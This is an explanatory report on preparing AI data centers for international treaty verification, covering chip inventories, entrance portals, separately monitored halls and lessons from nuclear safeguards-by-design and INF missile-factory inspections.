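# Designing new AI data centers for treaty verification

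## What a treaty would check inside an AI data center

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states in an international agreement can assess each other's compliance. The paper adds that whether states reach an agreement can depend on it, since a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may refuse a deal it would otherwise want. Inspectors have checked compliance at nuclear plants for decades. Several research groups now propose something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), focused on data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run large AI models.

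A treaty would check data centers because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are files that anyone can copy, which makes them hard to monitor. Chips are easier to monitor because they take up room, draw power and come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

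The terms of a treaty are still undecided. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a wider range of rules, from compulsory safety tests to limits on models specialized for military purposes. There is no known treaty of either sort, so the literature on inspecting AI data centers consists of proposals, with some borrowing from nuclear and export-control practice.

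Two roles appear in all of them. The *host* (some papers say "prover") is the state or operator whose data center is monitored, such as a cloud company with a large site in Texas or Guizhou. The *verifier* is the state or international body that checks whether the host keeps the agreement, such as an inspectorate that sends staff to the site.

### The building

A large AI data center usually takes its electricity from the high-voltage grid. A substation at the edge of the site lowers the voltage, and cables carry the power to the computer halls. Batteries supply power for the first minutes of an outage, and then diesel generators take over. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. A verifier who metered only the grid connection would miss whatever the generators and turbines supplied.

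The halls contain rows of racks, which are steel cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe. Each rack holds servers. A typical AI server has eight chips, though some newer designs connect 72 chips in one rack so that they work as a single machine.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and the cooling equipment makes the site recognizable from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give examples for the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit of computing power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, with cooling towers or water-cooled chillers that are unusual on such a small building. A thousand need only air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-meter container.

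An AI data center moves data on two networks. One connects the chips so that thousands of them can work on a single model. It carries an enormous amount of traffic, little of which needs to leave the building when a company trains a model at one site. The other network connects the site to the outside world through optical fibers, which typically run through underground ducts into one or two small rooms.

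Hardware enters and leaves through the loading dock, separately from people, who use a guarded lobby. Workers unpack new hardware at the dock, test it and wheel it to the data halls. Failed chips go back to the manufacturer, and operators replace whole generations of servers every few years, so a verifier counting chips has to keep track of constant arrivals and departures.

### What the host would have to show

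Most of the proposals would have the host show how many chips it has, that none arrive or leave without a record, and that the chips do only permitted work.

Counting the chips is close to ordinary stocktaking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns US export controls rather than a treaty, describes an inspector collecting the inventory list, the rack map and the shipping and receiving logs, then checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against what the owner reported to the government. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. Sampling from the list cannot reveal unlisted chips, so the verifier also has to know the building well enough to find them.

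A count also holds only for the day of the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, nuclear inspectors need *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that a monitored item or space has not changed unseen. In a data center, that might be unbroken camera footage of a hall's only door from one inspection to the next. A cheaper option is a *seal*, a tag, wire or loop of fiber that nobody can get past without leaving visible damage. An inspector might fix one to a rack of chips that the host has agreed to leave switched off.

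Checking what enters and leaves requires a *portal*, a controlled entrance where guards or instruments check and record people and equipment. One example is a loading dock with a scanner that reads the serial number of every passing server. Portals work best around a *monitored hall*, a room of AI servers with its own walls, entrances, power feeds and network links, so the verifier can monitor it separately from the rest of the site. A company could run the training that a treaty covers in one such hall and its payroll system next door, where inspectors don't need to go.

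Checking that the chips are in place does not show what they are computing. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's table. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach that limit in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. An inspector who came once a month and found every chip in place could have missed several prohibited runs.

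The verifier needs evidence from the machines while they run. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, the host declares which models it trained, and with what data and code, through technology that keeps the contents secret. The verifier then compares the declaration with independent measurements. A *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the data crossing a network link, could supply some of these measurements. For example, a tap on the cables between racks would collect traffic that the verifier could compare with the declared training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device, built around such taps, that would capture traffic for later checking. Power meters could supply more measurements, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that meters and bandwidth monitors added from outside cannot verify what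 is happening within the computation. Because the host will not want a rival's inspectors reading its models, Baker and colleagues would run the sensitive analysis on small clusters, housed in a secure room, that both sides can physically secure.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that hosts could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially. A designer preparing a building now would know fairly well what is needed to count chips, but much less about what is needed to check computations.

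### Three kinds of violation

Baker and colleagues sort violations by what the host has told the verifier. The first kind involves *declared use* of the chips. The host may admit that its chips ran a job but lie about which one, or it may describe the job truthfully and hope that nobody notices it lacked a required approval.

The second is *undeclared use at a known site*. The verifier has the chips on its list but doesn't know everything they are used for. For example, an operator might declare that a hall is used to answer customers' questions, but also train a new model there at night.

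The third is the *undeclared site*, a data center or computing cluster that the host hides from the verifier. This would usually be a separate building, but Baker and colleagues also include a cluster concealed inside a data center that the verifier already knows about, for example behind a wall that is not on the plans. The design of a declared building can help with that case. Good portals can also stop the host from secretly moving chips from a declared building to a hidden one. The design of declared buildings does not help against a hidden site that has its own supply of chips.

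Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating host will take the route least likely to be detected, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. In a hypothetical example, if the verifier would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time, undeclared use at a known site 80 percent of the time and a hidden site 30 percent of the time, the regime would catch such a host about 30 percent of the time. Raising the 80 percent to 95 would not change that. They note that a host may instead avoid the least visible route because it costs too much, or spread small violations over several routes at once.

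Larger data centers are harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify facilities above about 10 MW by their cooling equipment but may miss smaller ones. That threshold rests on a single open-source analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in a state that tried to hide them, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise expects large clusters to be known and monitored under an agreement, and covert violators to use small ones.

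It is also undecided which buildings a treaty would cover. Baker and colleagues consider only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which would limit coverage to a limited number of large industrial sites. Scher and colleagues' draft would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s, the number in two ordinary servers, so it could cover a university basement.

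### What the builder fixes and what can wait

Some of these checks depend on choices that a builder makes once, during construction, such as how many doors a hall has, whether two halls share a power feed, and whether all the fiber enters at one point. Other checks need only a portable device, such as a seal, that an inspector can bring. Designers need to know which checks belong in which group and how much a mistake would cost.

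A *retrofit* adds monitoring to a data center built without it, for example by clamping power meters onto the cables of a hall already in service. A *provision* is space, conduit, a mounting point or a connection that the builder includes so that monitoring equipment can be added later, such as an empty duct from the network room to a locked closet. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) encourages designers of nuclear plants to consider monitoring from the start. It calls this voluntary practice safeguards by design and lists a lower risk of costly retrofitting among the benefits.

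There are three views on how to prepare AI data centers for verification. One is to build verification into new data centers now, because walls and cable routes are expensive to move. Another is to retrofit existing sites first, because the chips are already there. The third is to wait until states have agreed on rules, because designing a building for the wrong treaty wastes money.

### The diplomatic position in November 2026

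As of late November 2026, the United States and China have no publicly known agreement to monitor data centers and no publicly known joint pilot. They do have a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that it would meet by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the November summit Scott Bessent described four aims for the dialogue, none of which was inspections: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and opening a direct channel for serious incidents.

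Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This understanding provides little basis for verification. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

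Statements by both Xi and Trump suggest they might go further. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump on "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But VOA reports that Trump has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and foreign inspectors in American data centers would be hard to reconcile with that position. In the week of the summit, his Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

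The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Researchers are only somewhat further along than the governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in which Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they think finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

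## What nuclear safeguards by design did and what it saved

Nuclear safeguards are the measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most states accept them under agreements linked to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. For decades, the IAEA usually had to fit its equipment into plants that engineers had designed without planning for safeguards.

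*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the problem back to 1969, when IAEA inspectors first worked at a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into bombs. West Valley was already running when the inspectors arrived, so they mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings. In those early years, design information for a new plant was not due to the IAEA until six months before the plant opened, when the building was already complete.

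The IAEA began to develop safeguards by design as a formal process in October 2008, at a workshop in Vienna with its member states, the European Commission and nuclear companies. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, 2010), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, lists what the IAEA hoped to gain: shorter and cheaper inspections, fewer retrofits, instruments it could share with operators, and room to add equipment later. The number of plants to inspect was growing, and inspectors' time was limited.

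The IAEA then wrote guidance for designers, with one volume for each type of facility. Whitlock's *Safeguards by Design* (2022) lists seven parts, from planning a plant to dismantling it.

### What happens at each stage

Safeguards by design is voluntary and adds no international legal duty. The IAEA's 2014 guide for reactor designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, describes the process as a dialogue rather than a set of specifications. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, must already send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorizes someone else to build one. It must also let inspectors in later. If a designer ignores the guidance, the operator will still have to make room for safeguards cameras. National regulators can write parts of the guidance into their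 own rules.

The main parties are the designer, the operator, the national safeguards authority and the IAEA. Formal messages to the IAEA go through the national authority, which can also arrange for the designer and the IAEA to talk directly. The table below combines the stages in the IAEA guide with the documents that Bjornard and colleagues describe.

| Stage | What the parties do | What they exchange |
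|---|---|---|
| Concept | The designer and operator tell the IAEA about the project through the national authority. The IAEA suggests possible safeguards measures. | Early design information and a schedule for each party's input |
| Preliminary design | The IAEA chooses provisional areas and points for measuring nuclear material. The designer checks that the instruments will have space, power and cabling. | Updated design information and a draft agreement on how safeguards will apply to the plant |
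| Final design | All parties review the detailed drawings and confirm that the safeguards equipment will work in the planned spaces. | Completed design questionnaire, drawings and equipment specifications |
| Construction | Inspectors compare the building with its declared design. Contractors install safeguards equipment. | Notices of design changes and drawings of the plant as built |
| Commissioning | The operator and the IAEA test the equipment, first without nuclear material and then with the first deliveries. | Test results and the final agreement for the plant |
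| Operation | The IAEA inspects the plant and rechecks its design. The operator declares any changes that affect safeguards. | Accounts of nuclear material and updated design information |

The design questionnaire gives the plant's location, capacity and process, and the material it will handle. Bjornard and colleagues have operators sending it during conceptual design, while the IAEA guide lists its preparation under final design. An agreement called a *facility attachment* sets out how the state's general obligations apply to the individual plant. Bjornard and colleagues also proposed a single safeguards report, begun at the concept stage and updated throughout, so that nobody would have to search several sets of project files for the requirements.

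The IAEA inspects a facility during and after construction to check whether it matches its declared design, a process called *design information verification*. At a reactor, inspectors may photograph the molds for a concrete wall before workers fill them. Later they walk through the building with the plans, looking for anything the drawings leave out.

The hardest question has been when to settle the requirements. Nuclear companies told the Idaho team that they wanted agreement by the end of preliminary design, because the layout is fixed then. This is usually possible for a familiar type of reactor, since the IAEA can start from what it did at the last one. But Bjornard and colleagues found that at large and complex plants the safeguards approach often keeps changing until shortly before start-up, so the designer may have to fix the layout before the IAEA has decided what to install.

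Designers can partly plan for safeguards equipment before its details are known if they settle a short list of basic needs by the end of preliminary design: floor space, electrical supply with backup, data links, and openings in walls for cables. In the IAEA guide's example, nobody can choose a camera's exact position until the room has a layout, but the designer can know much earlier that the camera will need good lighting, power and a clear view.

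### Three plants

*Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) gives two early examples, both of which began before the process had a name. The first is the CANDU, a Canadian reactor that refuels while running. Inspectors can count the fuel inside most reactors when they shut down to refuel, but they cannot reach a CANDU's fuel until it arrives in the storage pool for used fuel.

From the late 1970s, with Canadian research support, developers produced monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters that record each bundle on its way to the pool. These instruments preserve continuity of knowledge over fuel that nobody can see. They became part of the standard CANDU design, which spreads the development work over every reactor that uses it. Whitlock treats the case as a success but gives no figures for cost or reliability.

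His second example is the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which is easier to judge when compared with an older Japanese plant at Tokai. Tokai opened in 1978, and the IAEA had almost no say in its design. In 1987 the IAEA started an improvement plan for Tokai that addressed 28 needs and lasted about ten years. According to Ehinger and Johnson, new sensors for tracking liquid in the tanks proved very useful, but installing data lines in a finished plant was "nearly impossible". The IAEA also gave up on adding automatic sampling because it would have been too disruptive and expensive.

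The IAEA began work on Rokkasho in the same year, 1987, well before the plant was built. Japan had chosen a capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year, eight times Tokai's, and the IAEA had no model for inspecting anything so large. More than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met between 1988 and 1992 to recommend an approach. In 1991 the IAEA opened a dedicated project office, which eventually had about 35 staff.

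The result was an unusually well-monitored plant. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) counts more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Twelve cameras cover the pools of used fuel, and radiation detectors in the unloading canals show which way each load is moving. Inspectors helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks before the operator sealed the rooms around them. The IAEA and the Japanese government also share an on-site laboratory, so inspectors get results quickly and send fewer samples to Austria.

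Starting early did not prevent expensive mistakes. When the IAEA first saw the plans, it could not yet say in detail what it needed, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, had already signed contracts that made the design very hard to change. Work on the inspectors' data system began much too late, which forced costly changes to the way the operator formatted and sent its reports. The Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel and studied it carefully in advance, but no one noticed until commissioning that trapped air bubbles were distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut away metal sleeves inside the real tank, at great cost.

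Sharing instruments caused a different problem. The experts had recommended it to save money and space. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a conference paper from Japan Nuclear Fuel and the French-owned company Orano, the operator split the signals from its own equipment and sent a copy to the inspectors. But an inspector who relies on the operator's instrument needs *authentication*, meaning proof that the reading came from that instrument and that nobody altered it. Most of the shared systems were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that separate IAEA instruments might have been cheaper in the end.

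It is also unclear how well the finished system would catch cheating. Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) argued that it could not detect the diversion of large quantities of plutonium. Johnson and Ehinger agree in part, accepting that measurements of the material alone were too imprecise to detect the loss of a bomb's worth in time. A smaller German plant produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year from 30 tonnes of fuel, and at the same ratio Rokkasho would produce roughly 8,000 kilograms a year. A measurement error of 1 percent could then hide the loss of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

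The IAEA responded by continuously monitoring the whole process at Rokkasho to check that the operator was running the plant as declared. Johnson and Ehinger do not estimate how often the combined system would detect a diversion. Safeguards at the plant began in March 2006, but the 2019 paper still described full operation as a future event. Rokkasho is therefore good evidence about designing and installing safeguards early, but much weaker evidence about how they perform over decades of commercial use.

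### The evidence on cost

None of these publications measures a saving from safeguards by design. To measure one, someone would need to compare the costs of two similar plants, one where safeguards planning started early and one where it started late. Tokai and Rokkasho are a poor pair for this because Rokkasho is much larger and relies far more on automatic monitoring.

The most specific figure is the IAEA's estimate that putting safeguards in place can cost as little as 0.1 percent of a nuclear power plant's capital cost when designers address them early. For a hypothetical $10 billion plant, that would be $10 million. The IAEA doesn't explain how it reached the estimate, and "as little as" suggests the low end of a range. It says the cost can be significantly higher without good planning but not how much higher, so the estimate doesn't show how much early planning saves.

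A second set of numbers comes from research on large projects in general. Bjornard and colleagues reproduce a US Department of Energy chart in which about 70 percent of a project's lifetime cost is committed by the end of conceptual design. Little of that money has been spent by then, but early decisions largely determine later spending. For example, the owner of a building designed with four entrances has to guard all four for as long as it stands. The IAEA guide includes a similar chart, labeled as a hypothetical example, in which the cost of correcting a design fault grows by orders of magnitude as the project advances. Both charts give a reason to expect savings from early planning, but neither contains data on safeguards.

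The Idaho report's own contribution is a method called *life-cycle cost analysis*. The designer compares what a feature would add to construction costs with what it would save over the plant's life in inspections, sampling, staff time and interrupted production. Nuclear plants last around 50 years, so a small annual saving can justify a large initial expense. The report explains how to do the calculation but does not carry it out for a real plant.

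Bjornard and colleagues say that the method works only if owners count the IAEA's costs as well as their own, and that owners had no motivation to do so. Suppose a better layout would add $3 million to the cost of construction, and over 50 years would save the operator $40,000 a year and the IAEA $60,000 a year. (These numbers are invented and ignore interest.) The total saving would be $5 million, so the layout is worth building. But the operator would get back only $2 million of the $3 million it spent, so it would sensibly refuse.

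This helps explain the industry's caution. In 2009 four nuclear suppliers, including the operator of Rokkasho, reviewed the US proposals. The Idaho team reports that the companies strongly supported the general idea, but their main concern was that the process should stay voluntary and benefit everyone involved. Operators usually pay for the space, staff time and stoppages that safeguards require, although some governments reimburse them. If the process saved money only for inspectors, operators would have little reason to join. Bjornard and colleagues expected companies to adopt it if it cut their costs or helped them meet a requirement.

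The remaining evidence is expert judgment without figures. Whitlock writes that brackets, conduits and wall openings are a minor expense early in design but a significant one to retrofit once the design is final. Johnson and Ehinger expect building safeguards in to lower costs. Their examples from Tokai and Rokkasho make this believable because they describe specific equipment that someone had to rebuild or do without. But most of the people making the case had an interest in it. Whitlock works for the IAEA, and the US government office that was promoting safeguards by design paid for both the Idaho report and Ehinger and Johnson's 2009 study. It is reasonable to conclude that late changes to nuclear plants can be very expensive, but how much early planning saves on average is unknown.

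### What carries over to data centers

The most useful lesson for data centers is probably to provide for monitoring equipment before anyone has chosen it. The IAEA guide lists physical space, uninterruptible power and a way to send data as the three basic needs of the agency's equipment. It suggests providing cabling and wall openings even when the IAEA has not yet specified its instruments, because reliable power and secure data links are among the most expensive things to add later. Instruments also change, and photographs in the guide show the electronics for one kind of radiation measurement shrinking between 1987 and 2013. A data center designer facing similar uncertainty would do better to leave an empty duct and a spare electrical circuit than to build a bracket for one model of power meter.

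The experience at Rokkasho also suggests some practical precautions. A developer who wants to keep the option of verification should make sure that construction contracts allow later changes. If the verifier will use the host's own meters, the two sides should agree on authentication before anyone buys them. At Rokkasho, sensitive drawings could stay at the plant under the seals of both the IAEA and the Japanese government, and something similar might work for a data center's floor plans.

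The comparison also works fairly well for counting chips. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle nuclear material in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from those that handle it loose, as a liquid or powder. Chips are like the sealed items, because an inspector can count them, read their serial numbers and check that none has been swapped.

It works much less well for computation. Any nuclear material that enters a plant must either leave it or still be inside, and inspectors can weigh it, take samples and measure its radiation. They can even estimate how much plutonium is in Rokkasho's waste by measuring the neutrons given off by another element, curium. A training run leaves no comparable residue in a chip. It may leave logs and a trained model, but the host can delete these files or move them elsewhere.

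This matters most when monitoring fails. If a camera in a fuel store breaks for a week, the IAEA loses continuity of knowledge, but inspectors can measure the fuel again. They could not do the same for a week of computation that a broken network tap missed. Monitoring of computation would therefore need to be more reliable than much nuclear monitoring, with backup power and duplicate sensors, and it would have to start as soon as the chips do. The closest nuclear equivalent is the continuous process monitoring at Rokkasho, but even there inspectors can check the sensor readings by taking samples from the tanks.

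Retrofitting data centers may also be easier than nuclear experience suggests. At Rokkasho, radiation permanently closes off parts of the plant once it starts operating, so inspectors had to examine some pipes before then or risk never seeing them again. Technicians can enter a data hall at any time. They also replace the servers every few years and could add sensors to the racks when they do, though moving a wall or a main power feed would still be disruptive.

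Data centers are also built faster than nuclear plants. At Rokkasho, 19 years passed between the IAEA's first work on the plant and the start of safeguards. Companies often build a data center in a year or two, which leaves little time to exchange drafts at every stage. A verifier would probably have to publish standard requirements in advance, as the IAEA can nearly do for familiar reactor types. That is hard while methods for checking computation are still being developed.

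The largest difference between nuclear facilities and data centers is that nuclear safeguards are legally required, which is why safeguards by design can be voluntary. A reactor designer in Japan knows that inspectors will come and can only choose whether to prepare for them. A data center designer in Texas or Guizhou doesn't know whether inspectors will come, and could spend money on provisions that nobody ever uses.

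Even a treaty might not produce the conditions that the IAEA had in Japan. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states and accept inspections only at facilities they have offered. Bjornard and colleagues explain that an operator in such a state doesn't submit the design questionnaire until the IAEA has selected its plant from the government's list. The early exchanges that make up safeguards by design have mostly taken place in countries that had already agreed to inspections of all their nuclear material. At West Valley, the United States invited the IAEA to follow two batches of fuel.

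## Entrances, halls and construction checks

The closest precedent for monitoring the entrances of a data center is an arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each other's inspectors watch the gates of two rocket factories for more than a decade. They did so even though, as nuclear-weapon states, they could keep IAEA inspectors out of most of their plants. Entrances are among the hardest features to change once a building is finished, along with the outer walls, the division into halls, and anything the builders bury or wall over, so the case for building verification in early is strongest for these features.

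Suppose a company plans a 100 MW data center with ten halls of 10 MW each. It will accept monitoring in halls 1 to 8 but wants to keep halls 9 and 10 closed. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, each hall could hold 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. The monitored halls would hold 80,000 chips, and the closed halls would have room for 20,000.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

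The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. A factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk went on making an allowed long-range missile that partly resembled the SS-20, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20s were leaving among the permitted missiles. The On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), the Pentagon body that ran the American inspections, lists continuous portal monitoring among the ideas that the treaty introduced to US-Soviet arms control.

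*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for a banned American missile.

According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the inspectors at Votkinsk were interested only in rail cars large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile in its container. They could weigh and measure those cars, then take an image that showed the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister.

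The inspectors stayed outside the factory, so they did not learn what the workers were doing or how the permitted missile worked. They did not see its warhead either, because the Soviet military fitted it somewhere else. These limits probably made the arrangement easier for the Soviet side to accept.

Even so, the imaging caused a dispute. The Americans had brought an oversized X-ray machine called CargoScan, and in March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready (Lifflander, 2015). A missile left the plant during the argument, which Lifflander calls a rare low point. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials then agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the inspectors had the machine working by the end of the month, more than two years after the two countries signed the treaty. The host and verifier of a data center would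 do better to agree on their scanner before the first delivery.

Votkinsk is also an argument against the need for early design, because the factory was already making missiles when the Americans set up their portal outside. A fence with a few guarded gates could go around most existing data centers too.

A data center would be harder to monitor at the gate than a missile factory. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory only had to check what left, but a verifier counting chips has to watch for unlisted chips coming in as well as listed chips going out. An AI chip is also small enough to carry in a backpack, whereas a missile needs a rail car. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so a verifier cannot tell from the equipment alone whether its use is dangerous.

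### A portal for the example site

At the example site, all hardware enters through one loading dock, so the lobby guards can concentrate on bags and pockets while the dock staff handle crates. Fire rules also require emergency exits in each hall. The designer can make these doors open only from the inside and fit each with an alarm, a camera and a seal, so that any use leaves a record.

During a delivery, staff might unpack the servers in a bay that cameras cover completely. An inspector would weigh each server, read its serial number and those of its chips, and compare them with the manufacturer's shipping list. The inspector would then record which hall the server is going to, and a reader at the hall's door would confirm that it arrived. Failed hardware would leave by the same route, so that the record accounts for chips returned to the manufacturer.

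Printed serial numbers would not stop a state from substituting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving each chip an identity that is harder to fake, such as a secret key stored inside it. Many AI chips already have something similar, though it is unclear how well it would resist a state's attempts to fake it. The inspector has to switch the server on to check the key, so the dock needs a test bench with power, cooling and an isolated network connection.

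The same room could help the two sides trust the monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues note that if either side tests a device alone, the other may suspect tampering. They propose that engineers from both sides examine equipment together in a secure facility that both sides have checked.

The dock should also have space for at least two test benches. If the company filled the eight monitored halls over 200 working days, 50 servers would arrive each day. At ten minutes per server, testing them all on one bench would take more than eight hours. The verifier will also need a storeroom. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, gives the inspecting side the right to install listed equipment and to store spare parts for it at the site.

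START also limited what inspectors could examine. It used size criteria to decide which containers and vehicles might need a closer look, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) site. Under the inspection rules reproduced by FAS, inspectors had to leave a covered object alone if they could see that it was not something the treaty let them inspect. If they could not tell, they could investigate further. Similar limits would save time at a data center's busy loading dock. A pallet of air filters might pass after a glance, while staff would have to open a closed crate large enough for a server.

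Scher and Thiergart expect existing fences and cameras to be good enough if both sides can monitor them. They estimate this could be ready in less than two years, but their estimates assume strong political support, and they have low confidence in most of them.

### Monitored halls

A fence around the whole site would put halls 9 and 10 inside the monitored area. The host might want to exclude them, for example because of a contract with a bank or unannounced research. In a new building, the designer can instead draw a boundary around each hall, which is much harder in a finished building where the halls share doors, cables and ceiling space.

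The walls of a monitored hall have to reach the underside of the roof. If they stop at a suspended ceiling, someone could pass a server over the top. Each hall needs its own door onto a corridor, so that nobody has to walk through hall 8 to reach hall 9. Each hall also needs its own power feed, because a meter on a shared feed cannot show which hall is using the electricity. Network cables from hall 8 should not run through hall 9. Otherwise the chips in both halls could work together on a training run that the verifier saw only part of.

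With these divisions, the host can open hall 8 to inspectors without exposing hall 9. Harack and colleagues do not think inspectors would learn anything sensitive by merely walking past AI hardware. They would also allow cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors that could detect tampering but not what the chips are computing.

The verifier still could not ignore the closed halls. If they held 20,000 H100s, a training run there could reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in about 35 hours.

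One answer is to bring all the site's hardware in through the same dock and allow only ordinary servers into halls 9 and 10. The verifier would then know what kind of machines the halls held, but not what they were doing. If the host wanted AI chips in the closed halls, the states would have to negotiate an exemption. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with a limited number of exempt sites or workloads and tighten the limits over time.

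### Racks, halls and whole buildings

A verifier could also draw the boundary around a unit smaller than a hall. Harack and colleagues discuss the *pod*, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, such as a rack of 72. A pod is convenient to monitor because a single gateway machine could record what enters and leaves it. They suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other hardware to make it harder for nearby equipment to pick up its signals. A designer who wants this option has to include these gaps in the floor plan.

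Scher and Thiergart give another reason for small groups. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow connections to the rest of the hall could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables by eye, and cameras could watch for changes. The eight monitored halls would contain 625 such groups.

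Harack and colleagues warn that opening a pod for repairs puts verification at risk unless an inspector watches. If 5 percent of the 80,000 monitored chips failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 11 a day. If the boundary were around the hall instead, they could do this without an inspector beside them, and the portal would record the parts going in and out. The table compares the options, assuming four servers, or 32 chips, in each rack.

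| Boundary | Number in the example | Replacing a failed chip | What the host can keep closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 2,500 | An inspector watches the repair or checks the rack afterward | Individual racks |
| Hall | 8 | The hall's portal records the old and new parts | Halls 9 and 10 |
| Whole building | 1 | The loading dock records the old and new parts | Nothing in the building |

Harack and colleagues also consider a data center inside a shipping container, intended for militaries that cannot reveal where their computers are. Both sides would check the hardware at a shared facility. The host could then take the container anywhere, as long as the container's sensors kept reporting. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, since the sensor readings might reveal the location and a repair could require returning the container to the facility. Each container would hold about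 a hundred H100s, so the host would need 800 containers to match the eight monitored halls.

A verifier can use several boundaries at once. Harack and colleagues calculate that a host with a 20 percent chance of getting past one check and a 5 percent chance of getting past another has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. This is true only if the checks fail independently. A camera at the hall door and a seal on a rack might not fail independently if one technician could interfere with both.

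The most practical arrangement for the example site is probably a portal at each monitored hall, one loading dock for the whole site, and seals only on racks that are switched off.

### Keeping AI apart from other work

Scher and Thiergart would go further and build AI data centers with no other computing in them. One reason is that other computing would make it harder for a verifier to compare the site's electricity use with what the listed chips should need. If halls 9 and 10 ran ordinary cloud services whose demand varied between 10 and 20 MW, a meter at the site's grid connection could not distinguish that variation from an entire hall of AI chips switching on. They also want it to be possible to cut the power to an AI data center in an emergency, which would be much more disruptive if a bank's computers were in the same building.

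They also advise against putting AI data centers on military sites, where inspectors might see sensitive things on their way to the chips. Harack and colleagues agree, noting that even a brief look at advanced weapons can reveal too much. They recommend that states adopt this policy now, because an otherwise workable inspection plan might fail at a shared site, or the host might have to move the equipment quickly.

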